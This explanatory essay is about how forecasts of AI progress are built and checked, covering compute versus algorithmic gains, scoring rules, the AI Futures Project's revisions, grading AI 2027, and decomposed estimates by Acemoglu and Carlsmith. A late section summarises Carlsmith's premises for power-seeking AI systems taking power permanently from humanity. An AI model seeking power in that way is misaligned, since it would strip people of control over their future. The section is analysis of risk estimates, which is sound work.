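Training compute and algorithmic progress have both grown year after year, so a capability trend alone can't show how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues write the capability of a system as

C = k · ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is the capability gained when the logarithm of compute rises by 1, and b measures the quality of the methods. Better methods raise b, so a system needs less compute to reach the same capability.

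Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, its natural logarithm rose by 1.5 a year. If k, the capability gained per unit of log compute, is 0.20, compute accounts for 0.30 of the yearly rise and methods for 0.25. If k is 0.12, compute accounts for 0.18 and methods for 0.37. Both values give a total of 0.55, so they fit the trend equally well. But if compute stopped growing, the first would predict a rise of 0.25 a year and the second 0.37.

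To estimate k separately, Ho and colleagues needed systems that differ in compute but share the same methods. They found three suitable families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four systems in each. The average k was 0.168. With that value fixed, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier systems. The factor by which a year of better methods reduces the compute needed for a given capability is therefore

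exp(0.297 / 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6

The sixfold figure looks much less solid when each family supplies its own k.

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly reduction in compute needed | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The estimates range from no progress to fiftyfold. A lower k raises the estimate in two ways, because more of the trend is attributed to methods and that larger amount is then divided by a smaller number. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The gain at fixed compute varies less, from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. Forecasters estimating the effect of a cap on compute should therefore use that figure directly instead of converting it into a compute saving and back.

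The equation also assumes that k is constant, meaning that a new method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a company discovers the method while its training runs are small and then scales up, part of the measured fourfold gain comes from the extra compute. This matters for forecasts in which AI takes over research while the supply of chips stays roughly constant, because new methods would then get no such gain from extra compute.

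Davidson expects the bias to be small in practice. Suppose a company trains with 10²⁵ operations one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next, and last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new system, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. At last year's scale of 10²⁵ operations, the new methods might match what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. These figures are also invented, and he asks companies to publish the real ones.

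The same difficulty affects METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but experiments also use compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. In an equation Tadepalli takes from Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If both double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would multiply it by only 1.46. Once Tadepalli counts the extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50 percent. One could still credit AI with the extra compute's contribution, since AI gave the company the reason to buy it. But counting compute separately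 would help a regulator who wanted to slow progress see that restricting compute for experiments could work.

### Training compute that outsiders got wrong

All these calculations need a figure for training compute, which most companies keep secret. Kaplan disclosed that most of 2026's Claude systems were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, correcting outside estimates that were typically too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish added that some used considerably fewer. He considered the disclosure commercially costly but more important than continued secrecy.

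backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes the gap larger for anyone who had estimated pretraining alone. In the replies, the analyst Vladimir Nesov reconsidered his guess that Anthropic had initially trained its Opus 4 systems with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He now thinks it may have used the equivalent of 25,000 H100 processors instead of 50,000, and less efficient arithmetic. He had worked backwards from prices and profit margins, so he also had to change his assumptions about the systems' size and how fully Anthropic uses its chips.

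The effect of an error in compute estimates on a fitted model depends on which systems the error covers. In Ho and colleagues' equation, overstating compute by a factor of 3 understates b by 0.168 × ln(3), or 0.18, which is more than seven months of algorithmic progress. If outsiders overstated every system's compute by the same factor, b would be too low throughout, but its yearly rise would still be right. If they overstated only recent systems, the modeller would credit compute with gains that came from better methods. Suppose a two-year record has correct figures at the start and threefold overestimates at the end. True yearly algorithmic progress is then √3 times the estimate, so a measured sixfold rate should be about tenfold.

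Anthropic's statement doesn't show which case applies. It gives only a ceiling for most of one year's systems, and Ho and colleagues published before any of those systems came out. The statement suggests that anyone who updates Ho and colleagues' estimate with outside figures for 2026 will understate algorithmic progress. The same error affects rules based on compute. A system below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations may be more capable than its compute suggests, and McCandlish said Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

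### Allowing for error in the model itself

A forecaster can have good data and a careful fit and still use equations that are wrong. Monte Carlo simulation doesn't cover this if every run uses the same equations. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed adding the model's own error to the calibration. Leaving out a scaling factor, their equation is

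z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is an observation, x is the condition under which it was made (such as the date), and η(x, θ) is the model's output with parameters θ. The discrepancy, δ(x), is the gap between the model and reality that would remain even with the best possible parameters, and ε is random measurement error.

Suppose time horizons follow the accelerating curve in the first table, and a forecaster measures them perfectly every six months for two years. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these five points has an R² of 0.99. It forecasts about 350 hours for the end of the third year, and the upper end of the usual 95 percent interval is about 1,400 hours. The true value is 9,900 hours. The interval is too narrow because its formula treats the gaps between the line and the data as random scatter, when they are the start of a bend. Daily measurements would narrow the interval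 further by making the estimated slope more precise, but the forecast would be about as wrong.

In this example the discrepancy δ is less than 0.4 doublings within the data and nearly 5 a year later, so a forecaster who included it would report a much wider interval for the third year than for the second. How much wider is hard to say, because the data can reveal δ only where there are observations. Beyond them, any estimate of its size depends on how quickly the forecaster assumes the model could go wrong. The data may also fail to separate δ from θ, since a different slope with a small discrepancy can match them as well as the original slope with a larger one.

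The AI Futures Project's revisions indicate how large the term should be. With Lifland's median parameters, the *AI 2027* model put a superhuman coder in January 2027, while its December 2025 successor put it in December 2031. About three of those five years came from changes to the equations, and the other two came from new parameter estimates and slower projected growth in compute and staff. Of the three years from the equations, two came from reducing AI's modeled effect on research before the milestone, including a correction for diminishing returns, and one came from adding compute for experiments. Under the new model, the milestone had only a 9 percent chance of arriving before the old model's median date.

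In December 2025, Lifland informally adjusted the new model's forecast to allow for further mistakes, which moved its median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. A discrepancy term would normally widen the range in both directions, but his adjustment mostly made the forecast later. The next large surprise was in the opposite direction, when Lifland and colleagues found in November 2026 that progress had been faster than even Kokotajlo's version of the model predicted.

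## How are the forecasts checked, and how accurate have they been?

The AI Futures Project's forecasts can be shown to be wrong in this way because it publishes its dates and probabilities in advance. Many models of AI progress have been given only easier checks, and a good result on an easy check is weak evidence that a model can forecast.

The easiest check is how closely a model fits the data the modeller used. But she can try several equations and keep the one that fits best, so a close fit may reflect little more than repeated attempts. The two reinforcement learning curves described earlier both had an R² above 0.99 but gave different forecasts.

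A backtest is harder to pass, because the model is fitted only to data up to a past date. But the modeller knows what happened next, which can influence her choice of equation, benchmarks and cutoff. A strict backtest would also re-estimate every input using only what was known at the time. On the Epoch index, for example, later results change the estimated difficulty of old benchmarks. When Epoch AI compared families of curves, it used many cutoffs, which at least makes the result depend less on any one cutoff.

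The best evidence of accuracy comes from forecasts published before the event, since nobody can adjust them to fit the outcome. Marin published its forecast of Delphi's final loss in advance, and the error was 0.2 percent. Forecasts of when AI will reach some ability are harder to assess, partly because they are usually given as probabilities.

### Scoring a distribution

One standard method, the logarithmic score, takes the probability p that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

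S = ln(p)

A probability of 90 percent for the outcome that occurred scores −0.11, 50 percent scores −0.69 and 4 percent scores −3.22, with scores closer to zero being better. A forecaster's expected score is best when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes that an event has a 30 percent chance, her expected score is −0.61 if she says 30 percent, −0.69 if she says 50 percent and −0.76 if she says 10 percent.

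When the forecast is of a date, p is the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the date when the event occurs. Suppose two people both expect a milestone in January 2028, with standard deviations of one year and three years. If the milestone arrives a year late, the more confident forecaster scores −1.4 and the more cautious one −2.1. If it arrives four years late, they score −8.9 and −2.9.

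Before a milestone arrives, a forecast can be scored only on the probability it gave to the milestone not having happened yet, and that score is weak evidence of accuracy. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder (AC) was 14 months earlier than Halstead's, but Lifland and colleagues show that both gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by January 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, both get the same score, −0.11.

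### Why one history gives few tests

Forecasts of overall AI progress are harder to check than weather forecasts, which can be scored hundreds of times a year, or scaling laws, which can be tested by training another series of systems. AI progress as a whole happens only once, and forecasts of benchmark scores, time horizons, revenue and uplift all depend on the same few systems from the same few companies, so they tend to be wrong together.

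Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent ones. Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. A group that made twenty predictions in 2025 and found most of them too low has therefore learned roughly one thing, that progress was faster than it thought. It hasn't learned that its method is biased, because another history might have turned out slower.

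### A backtest and a live test of the Epoch trend

Ho and colleagues ran a backtest that extended the frontier trend from September 2024, and its forecasts for the following year were slightly low. That is a good result for a straight line, given that reasoning systems arrived just after the cutoff, but it is only one test over one year.

In the published trend, frontier capability rises by an estimated 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67, and reaches about 4.4 units in October 2028. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026 allows a stronger check of this trend because it came after publication and so was not used in the fit.

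The comparison requires converting units into points on the published index. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and on the original scale GPT-5 scores 2.65. However, Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which score 1.81 (June 2024) and 1.97 (October 2024). With the June version, 20 points correspond to 0.84 units, so one unit is 23.8 points and the trend is 13.1 points a year. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, 1.26 years later. The prediction is therefore

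150 + 13.1 × 1.26 ≈ 166.5

| | June version as anchor | October version as anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Points per unit | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Trend, points a year | 13.1 | 16.2 |
| Prediction for 9 November 2026 | 166.5 | 170.3 |
| Range, from the interval for the trend | 163.5 to 170.0 | 166.6 to 174.8 |
| Actual score minus prediction | 7.5 | 3.7 |

Progress was faster than the trend predicted with either anchor. Fable 5.2 arrived about seven months earlier than predicted with the June anchor and about three months earlier with the October anchor. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose by 19.1 points a year, which is 1.46 or 1.18 times the predicted pace, depending on the anchor.

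The June anchor is probably the right one. On Anthropic's version of the index, the June system scores 130 and the October one 133. GPT-4.5's capability converts to 137 points with the June anchor, matching its score on Anthropic's index, and to 133.5 with the October anchor. The two indices aren't strictly comparable, so this is only weak evidence.

Starting the line at GPT-5 doesn't seem to distort the result, since the line gives the same 4.4 units for October 2028 that Ho and colleagues published. But the ranges in the table are too narrow, because they include the uncertainty in the slope but not the scatter of individual systems around the line or the effect of refitting the index since 2025.

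The result also depends on when the trend is checked. In mid-August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the frontier at 161. The June anchor predicts 163.4 for that date, so the trend would have looked slightly too fast. Twelve weeks later the record was 13 points higher, while the pace Lifland and colleagues were using, 15 points a year, implied a rise of 3.5. One exceptional release can make a trend that looked too fast look too slow, and the next few systems will show whether Fable 5.2 was a one-time jump or part of a faster trend.

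### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon an AI system would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The best system at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would be somewhat less than 20 hours. Because the recent pace might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

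The forecast looked too low within weeks. In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach Cotra's median. In March she wrote that such a slowdown was no longer very plausible. The 12-hour estimate was noisy, but she had other evidence. METR's set had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours at the end of the year.

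A lognormal curve fitted to her January percentiles gives about a 1 percent chance of a time horizon above 100 hours, so the January forecast will score very badly if her revised guess is right. But METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and nearly all of her original range lies above that. Although the forecast was precise, the measure meant to settle it became unreliable before the forecast date.

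Her mistake was common in this period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, as were the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd's own extrapolation, from March 2025, was also an underestimate, although the four sources of progress he expected to continue did.

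By the argument about independent tests, Todd's scores count as one large surprise that hit nearly everyone. A check in the summer of 2025 would have looked different. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He found that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, but this was still well short of the fast case. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can, was substantially less likely to arrive before 2029 than he had thought.

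### Old equations with newer data

Some forecasts can be checked partway by replacing their projected inputs with the observed values. Davidson's takeoff model put AGI at about 2040 with the settings he chose in 2023. Training compute and algorithmic progress both grew faster than he assumed. With the newer data, the same equations give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Most of a decade's difference therefore came from two inputs that Davidson could have got right without changing his theory. The rerun doesn't test that theory. His central figure of 10³⁶ operations for full automation is as uncertain as before, and if the true figure is much higher, the faster inputs have only changed the forecast from too late to too early.

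Older compute-based forecasts have a mixed record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s. Their forecasts look good today, but people are more likely to remember forecasts that do.

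### The AI Futures Project's revisions

No other group has published as many dated versions of a forecast. The versions need to be compared carefully because the milestones changed. The 2025 model predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than AC, so the 2025 dates should be later than AC dates from an otherwise identical model. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) comes later still.

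The December 2025 revision can be measured on one milestone, the superhuman coder. The developers attribute the five-year delay, from January 2027 to December 2031 with Lifland's median parameters, to four causes:

| Cause | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| Updated parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
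| Compute for experiments added to the equations | 1 year |

New measurements explain little of this change in the forecasts. The developers attribute only 0.6 years directly to them, because time horizons at 80 percent success had grown more slowly than expected. Part of the largest delay came from fixing a programming error that had made AI assistance arrive too early in the simulation. The old model was clearly worse, but events since then have moved the forecasts back towards its dates. Correcting some of a model's errors can make its forecast less accurate if other errors had been offsetting them.

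After that, every revision shortened the forecast. These are the medians for AC, including each developer's adjustments:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the AI Futures Project gave mostly empirical reasons for changing its forecasts, including METR's revised measurements, newly tested systems that continued the fast trend, and the annualised revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which had passed $2.5 billion nine months after release. Kokotajlo also relied on judgement, as Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought AC required from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that cut accounts for about six months of his total shift of more than a year.

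The August revision was smaller. It added the uplift and revenue anchors, and Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that the dates from all three anchors agreed closely. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

These revisions can be used to check whether the forecasts are consistent, but not whether they are accurate, because AC hasn't arrived. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next time should move it now. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said he had private information that pointed to shorter timelines and expected his next update to go that way, but he still set his date a year later than the model's. His statement suggests that his published date was later than his information justified. It is better evidence of this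 than three shifts in the same direction would be, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The creators of the *AI 2027* scenario compared its dated predictions with events. For each measure, they calculated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 50 percent means that progress was half as fast as predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found an overall pace of about 65 percent.

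That figure depends on how they combined the measures. Averaging by category, which they preferred, gave 58 to 66 percent, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. They raised the overall figure to about 75 percent when more data came in, and by August the range was 70 to 90 percent. In the scenario, AC arrives 1.75 years after publication, so this range implies a date between March and October 2027. The choice of averaging method therefore moves the date by about seven months, and neither date would make a scenario written in April 2025 badly wrong.

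The less numerical predictions also had mixed results. The scenario's chapter for early 2026, about the automation of coding, matched events well. In it, China's best systems are about six months behind America's, and the gap on the index was about four months. In the chapter for mid-2026, the Chinese government merges its AI companies' projects, which had not happened as far as Lifland and colleagues could tell. Their largest error was in public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, although they felt sure that attention had grown. They wondered whether they should have picked another measure, but dropping this one after seeing the result would have raised the score.

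A different comparison makes the scenario look far too fast. Naam found that the scenario's time horizons, at 80 percent success, are 111 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 114 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to read the scenario's time horizons as the length of real projects. It is a less fair test of the forecast, because the forecasters had METR's tidier tasks in mind.

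### The surprise of November 2026

As of the August grading, uplift was well behind the scenario. Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the probability of such a speedup had been less than 4 percent.

A result that unlikely scores −3.2 or worse. Anyone who makes many forecasts will see a few 4 percent events, but this one concerned the quantity the model was built to predict, only three months ahead. Other specialists were surprised too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that the speedup was much larger than he had realised or expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought many people were only now making revisions they should have made months earlier, when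 the companies described their own pace.

How surprising the result is depends on METR's central estimate. METR would also not be surprised by a total acceleration factor of only 1.3. If AI caused 80 percent of the extra speed in that case, it would contribute a factor of about 1.2, and the model must have assigned that a higher probability than 1.7.

### Keeping the simulations that match

Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulations that agreed with the new estimate. The table illustrates this with 1,000 invented simulations, sorted into four groups.

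| Path of the simulation | Number | AI-driven acceleration, May 2026 | AI-driven acceleration, November 2026 | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 700 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2032 |
| Moderate | 264 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2029 |
| Sudden surge | 24 | 1.0 | 1.7 | January 2027 |
| Steady climb | 12 | 1.2 | 1.7 | August 2027 |

The median date for SAR across all 1,000 simulations is 2032. Requiring an acceleration of 1.7 in November removes the slow and moderate groups and leaves 36 simulations, with a median of January 2027. Also requiring 1.2 in May removes the sudden surges and leaves 12 simulations, with a median of August 2027.

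The real results followed the same pattern, with a later date for SAR once the developers added the figure for May. Lifland and colleagues also used several simpler methods:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on November | February 2027 |
| Recent pace of progress extended to research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
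| Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date. Unlike most of the simpler methods, it lets automation speed up further progress, and in the typical simulation that passes its filter, AI already has good research taste. The developers estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that an AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The simpler methods don't use the tail of the model's distribution, so they give the 2027 forecast some separate support. But they rely heavily on data from Anthropic, so they count as fewer than four independent checks.

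Filtering on a single number also ignores the error in that number. In the invented example, suppose METR is a fifth as likely to report 1.7 when the true value is 1.3 as when it is 1.7, and a hundredth as likely when the true value is 1.1. If the simulations are weighted accordingly, the 36 fast ones keep their full weight, the 264 moderate ones count as 53, and the 700 slow ones count as 7. The fast simulations then have 38 percent of the total weight, and the median is 2029 instead of January 2027. If anything, these assumptions understate the measurement error, given how wide a range METR allows. When a result is very unlikely under a model, measurement error is often the more likely explanation.

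### Why the tail depends on the structure

Many combinations of parameters give similar results in the middle of a distribution, so a mistake in one assumption may not matter much there. Simulations reach the tail only when several parameters are extreme together. How often that happens, and what follows, depends on the shapes and correlations the developers chose, which no data could have tested.

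An earlier result from the same model illustrates this. In December 2025, 17 percent of the simulations with Lifland's parameters had a feedback from research taste at least as strong as in *AI 2027*. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, the share was about 35 percent. Part of that increase came from the developers' assumption that taste tends to improve quickly in simulations where coding does. Kokotajlo said at the time that he wasn't sure early milestones go with fast takeoffs. If they don't, filtering the simulations by evidence about the present changes the forecast on the basis of a correlation that doesn't exist.

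A surprising result should also lower confidence in the equations. Suppose the developers were 90 percent sure of their equations and gave a 10 percent chance to a rival set, in which AI provides a large early speedup and then stalls on work it can't do. If the observed speedup had a 4 percent chance under the original equations and a 30 percent chance under the rival set, Bayes' rule compares 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 with 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.030. Confidence in the original equations falls from 90 to 55 percent. Filtering leaves out this step, because it keeps confidence in the original equations at 100 percent however poorly they predicted the result.

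Also, a filter can select only from the futures that the equations produce. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the AI Futures Model treats the step from SAR to an AI that beats top experts at nearly everything as one more research milestone. People who expect slow progress usually dispute that step, arguing that AI will need data from other fields, which faster AI research can't supply. METR studied only AI research at one company, so its findings don't test the model's assumption about this step, and the forecast of 35 to 65 percent depends on that assumption.

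He also doubts the speedup itself. Anthropic's staff informally reported doing their work 12 times as fast, and in an earlier article he showed that even a factor of 7 could explain most of the acceleration. He now finds 7 implausible, since it would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff, or 30 percent of its compute, to keep current systems instead of going back to GPT-5.2. With the same assumptions, Tadepalli calculates that labour is about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

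OpenAI's question compares new AI with older AI rather than with no AI, so its answers understate the total effect, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher. Still, the choice of evidence greatly affects a filter's result. In the invented table, an acceleration of 1.1 would keep the slow simulations and leave the median at 2032. Mowshowitz, who accepts that progress is speeding up, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent.

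The filtered forecast is easy to test because its median is only three months after publication. SAR's failure to arrive by the spring of 2027 would be only weak evidence against the forecast, since half of the surviving simulations have later dates. Measuring the acceleration itself should be more informative. In the simulations that reach SAR during 2027, AI's contribution keeps rising to well above 1.7 in the months before, so a new measurement still near 1.7 would count against most of them.

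## When is it better to forecast in separate steps?

Tadepalli disputes one step of the AI Futures Model, from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to an AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, but he can't replace that step without changing the simulation. If the forecast were made in separate steps, he could put in his own number for that one and recalculate.

### Acemoglu's estimate of productivity

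Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, over ten years. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result from the economics of productivity:

productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If something that makes up 5 percent of an economy's costs becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same goods with 0.5 percent fewer resources. Acemoglu takes his inputs from other researchers' studies.

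| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect, weighted by wages | 19.9 percent |
| Share of those tasks that AI can do profitably within ten years | 23 percent |
| Tasks affected (19.9 percent × 23 percent) | 4.6 percent |
| Saving on labour costs in those tasks | 27 percent |
| Saving on total costs in those tasks | 14.4 percent |
| Productivity gain over ten years (4.6 percent × 14.4 percent) | 0.66 percent |

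The saving on total costs is smaller than the saving on labour because labour makes up a little over half of costs. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, and the 27 percent is the average from two studies, one of writing and one of customer service. Acemoglu thinks AI will save less on tasks that are harder to learn, and allowing for this lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent.

The calculation shows how much each input matters. If AI could profitably do half of the exposed tasks instead of 23 percent, the gain would be 1.4 percent. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps the formula but re-estimates both factors from newer studies and counts more occupations as affected. In GATE, by contrast, the effect of automation on output depends on investment, chip costs and the substitution parameter, so a reader would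 have to rerun the model to isolate it.

Different inputs to the formula also can't explain why Acemoglu's forecast is so far below GATE's. Even if AI did every exposed task for free, the formula would give a gain of about 20 percent over the whole decade. With GATE's default settings, Potlogea and Ho got growth of 23 percent in 2027 alone. The gap must therefore come from different assumptions about which tasks AI will ever be able to do, or from effects that the formula leaves out.

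The main effect missing from Acemoglu's estimate is feedback through research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he dismisses this channel in a single sentence, although even a mild change, such as more fields making discoveries with compute-intensive methods, could double productivity growth. Doubling a growth rate of 1 percent a year would add about 10 percent to productivity over a decade, some 15 times his estimate. His estimate also relies on Hulten's theorem, which is an approximation for small changes. The theorem takes the affected share of the economy as given, but a large fall in the cost of some tasks would change how much the economy uses them.

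### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at powerful tasks, make plans, and understand how power would help them | 65 percent | 65 percent |
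| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40 percent | 21 percent |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 14 percent |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
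| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He warns readers not to rely heavily on the numbers, which he offers mainly to make disagreement more productive.

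Forecasting in separate steps can show where forecasters disagree. When a panel of superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's argument in 2023, their combined figures were higher than his on the first three premises and much lower on the last three. They gave a 25 percent chance to trillion-dollar failures and only a 5 percent chance that those failures would lead to a permanent loss of power. The disagreement was therefore about whether people would contain the damage, not about whether such AI would exist. A simulation of AI research could not have shown this, because such simulations only model what AI can do.

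The chain has no equation for how society responds to failures. Carlsmith expects early accidents to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, which would change how companies build the next systems. He also discusses the opposite feedback, in which AI automates AI development and leaves people less time to learn from each failure. He takes both into account when he chooses his probabilities, but the reader sees only the resulting probabilities. He writes that such futures are hard to analyse because "so many actors, factors, and feedback loops are in play".

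### How errors combine

Multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms, which makes the total error easy to calculate. Suppose there are n factors, the error in the logarithm of each has standard deviation s, and the errors have an average correlation of r. The standard deviation of the total is then

s · √(n + n(n − 1)·r)

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the total is s√n, because some errors cancel. If they all move together, r is 1 and the total is s·n. The table shows the result when each factor could easily be double or half its true value.

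| Number of factors | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Errors move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 9 | 68 | 1,024 |

With six factors, even a modest correlation almost triples the typical error. (The formula suits quantities better than probabilities, which can't exceed 1.)

Acemoglu's errors are probably correlated. Better AI systems would increase the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks it can do profitably, and the saving on each. If all three figures are too low by a factor of 1.5, the estimate is too low by a factor of 3.4, and the gain should be 2.2 percent. A single model can represent this correlation directly by making all three figures depend on one measure of capability.

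Carlsmith found a similar sensitivity. His results ranged from about 1 percent with low values for all the premises to about 40 percent with high values. His 5 percent estimate corresponds to an average of about 61 percent per premise, and the 40 percent result to about 86 percent. He also drew each premise's probability at random from a range, which narrowed the spread somewhat, but he notes that this did not capture some of the correlations.

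The superforecasters' figures may show the same effect. Their combined probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2 percent, but their combined estimate for the whole argument was 1 percent. This can happen when people who give one premise a high probability tend to give the others high probabilities too. Suppose one person gives each of two premises 90 percent and another gives each 10 percent. The average for each premise is 50 percent, and these averages multiply to 25 percent. But the two people's own products are 81 percent and 1 percent, which average 41 percent.

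### Does multiplying probabilities drive the answer too low?

During the 2016 US primaries, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, criticised a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance of passing each stage, and so about a 2 percent chance of passing all six. After Trump passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74 percent.

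Splitting a forecast into stages can make an outcome look too unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and attributes it to three errors. Forecasters don't revise the probabilities of later stages enough to reflect the assumed success of earlier ones. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. For example, if six stages each have a true probability of 95 percent, the chance that all succeed is 74 percent. A cautious forecaster who gives each stage 80 percent gets 26 percent.

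He called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work an especially bad example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter defended part of the criticism. If the early stages of cryonics go well, a likely reason is that it has become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds at most later stages. Adjusting about 30 probabilities for such possibilities is very hard. Another commenter, who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, reported that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

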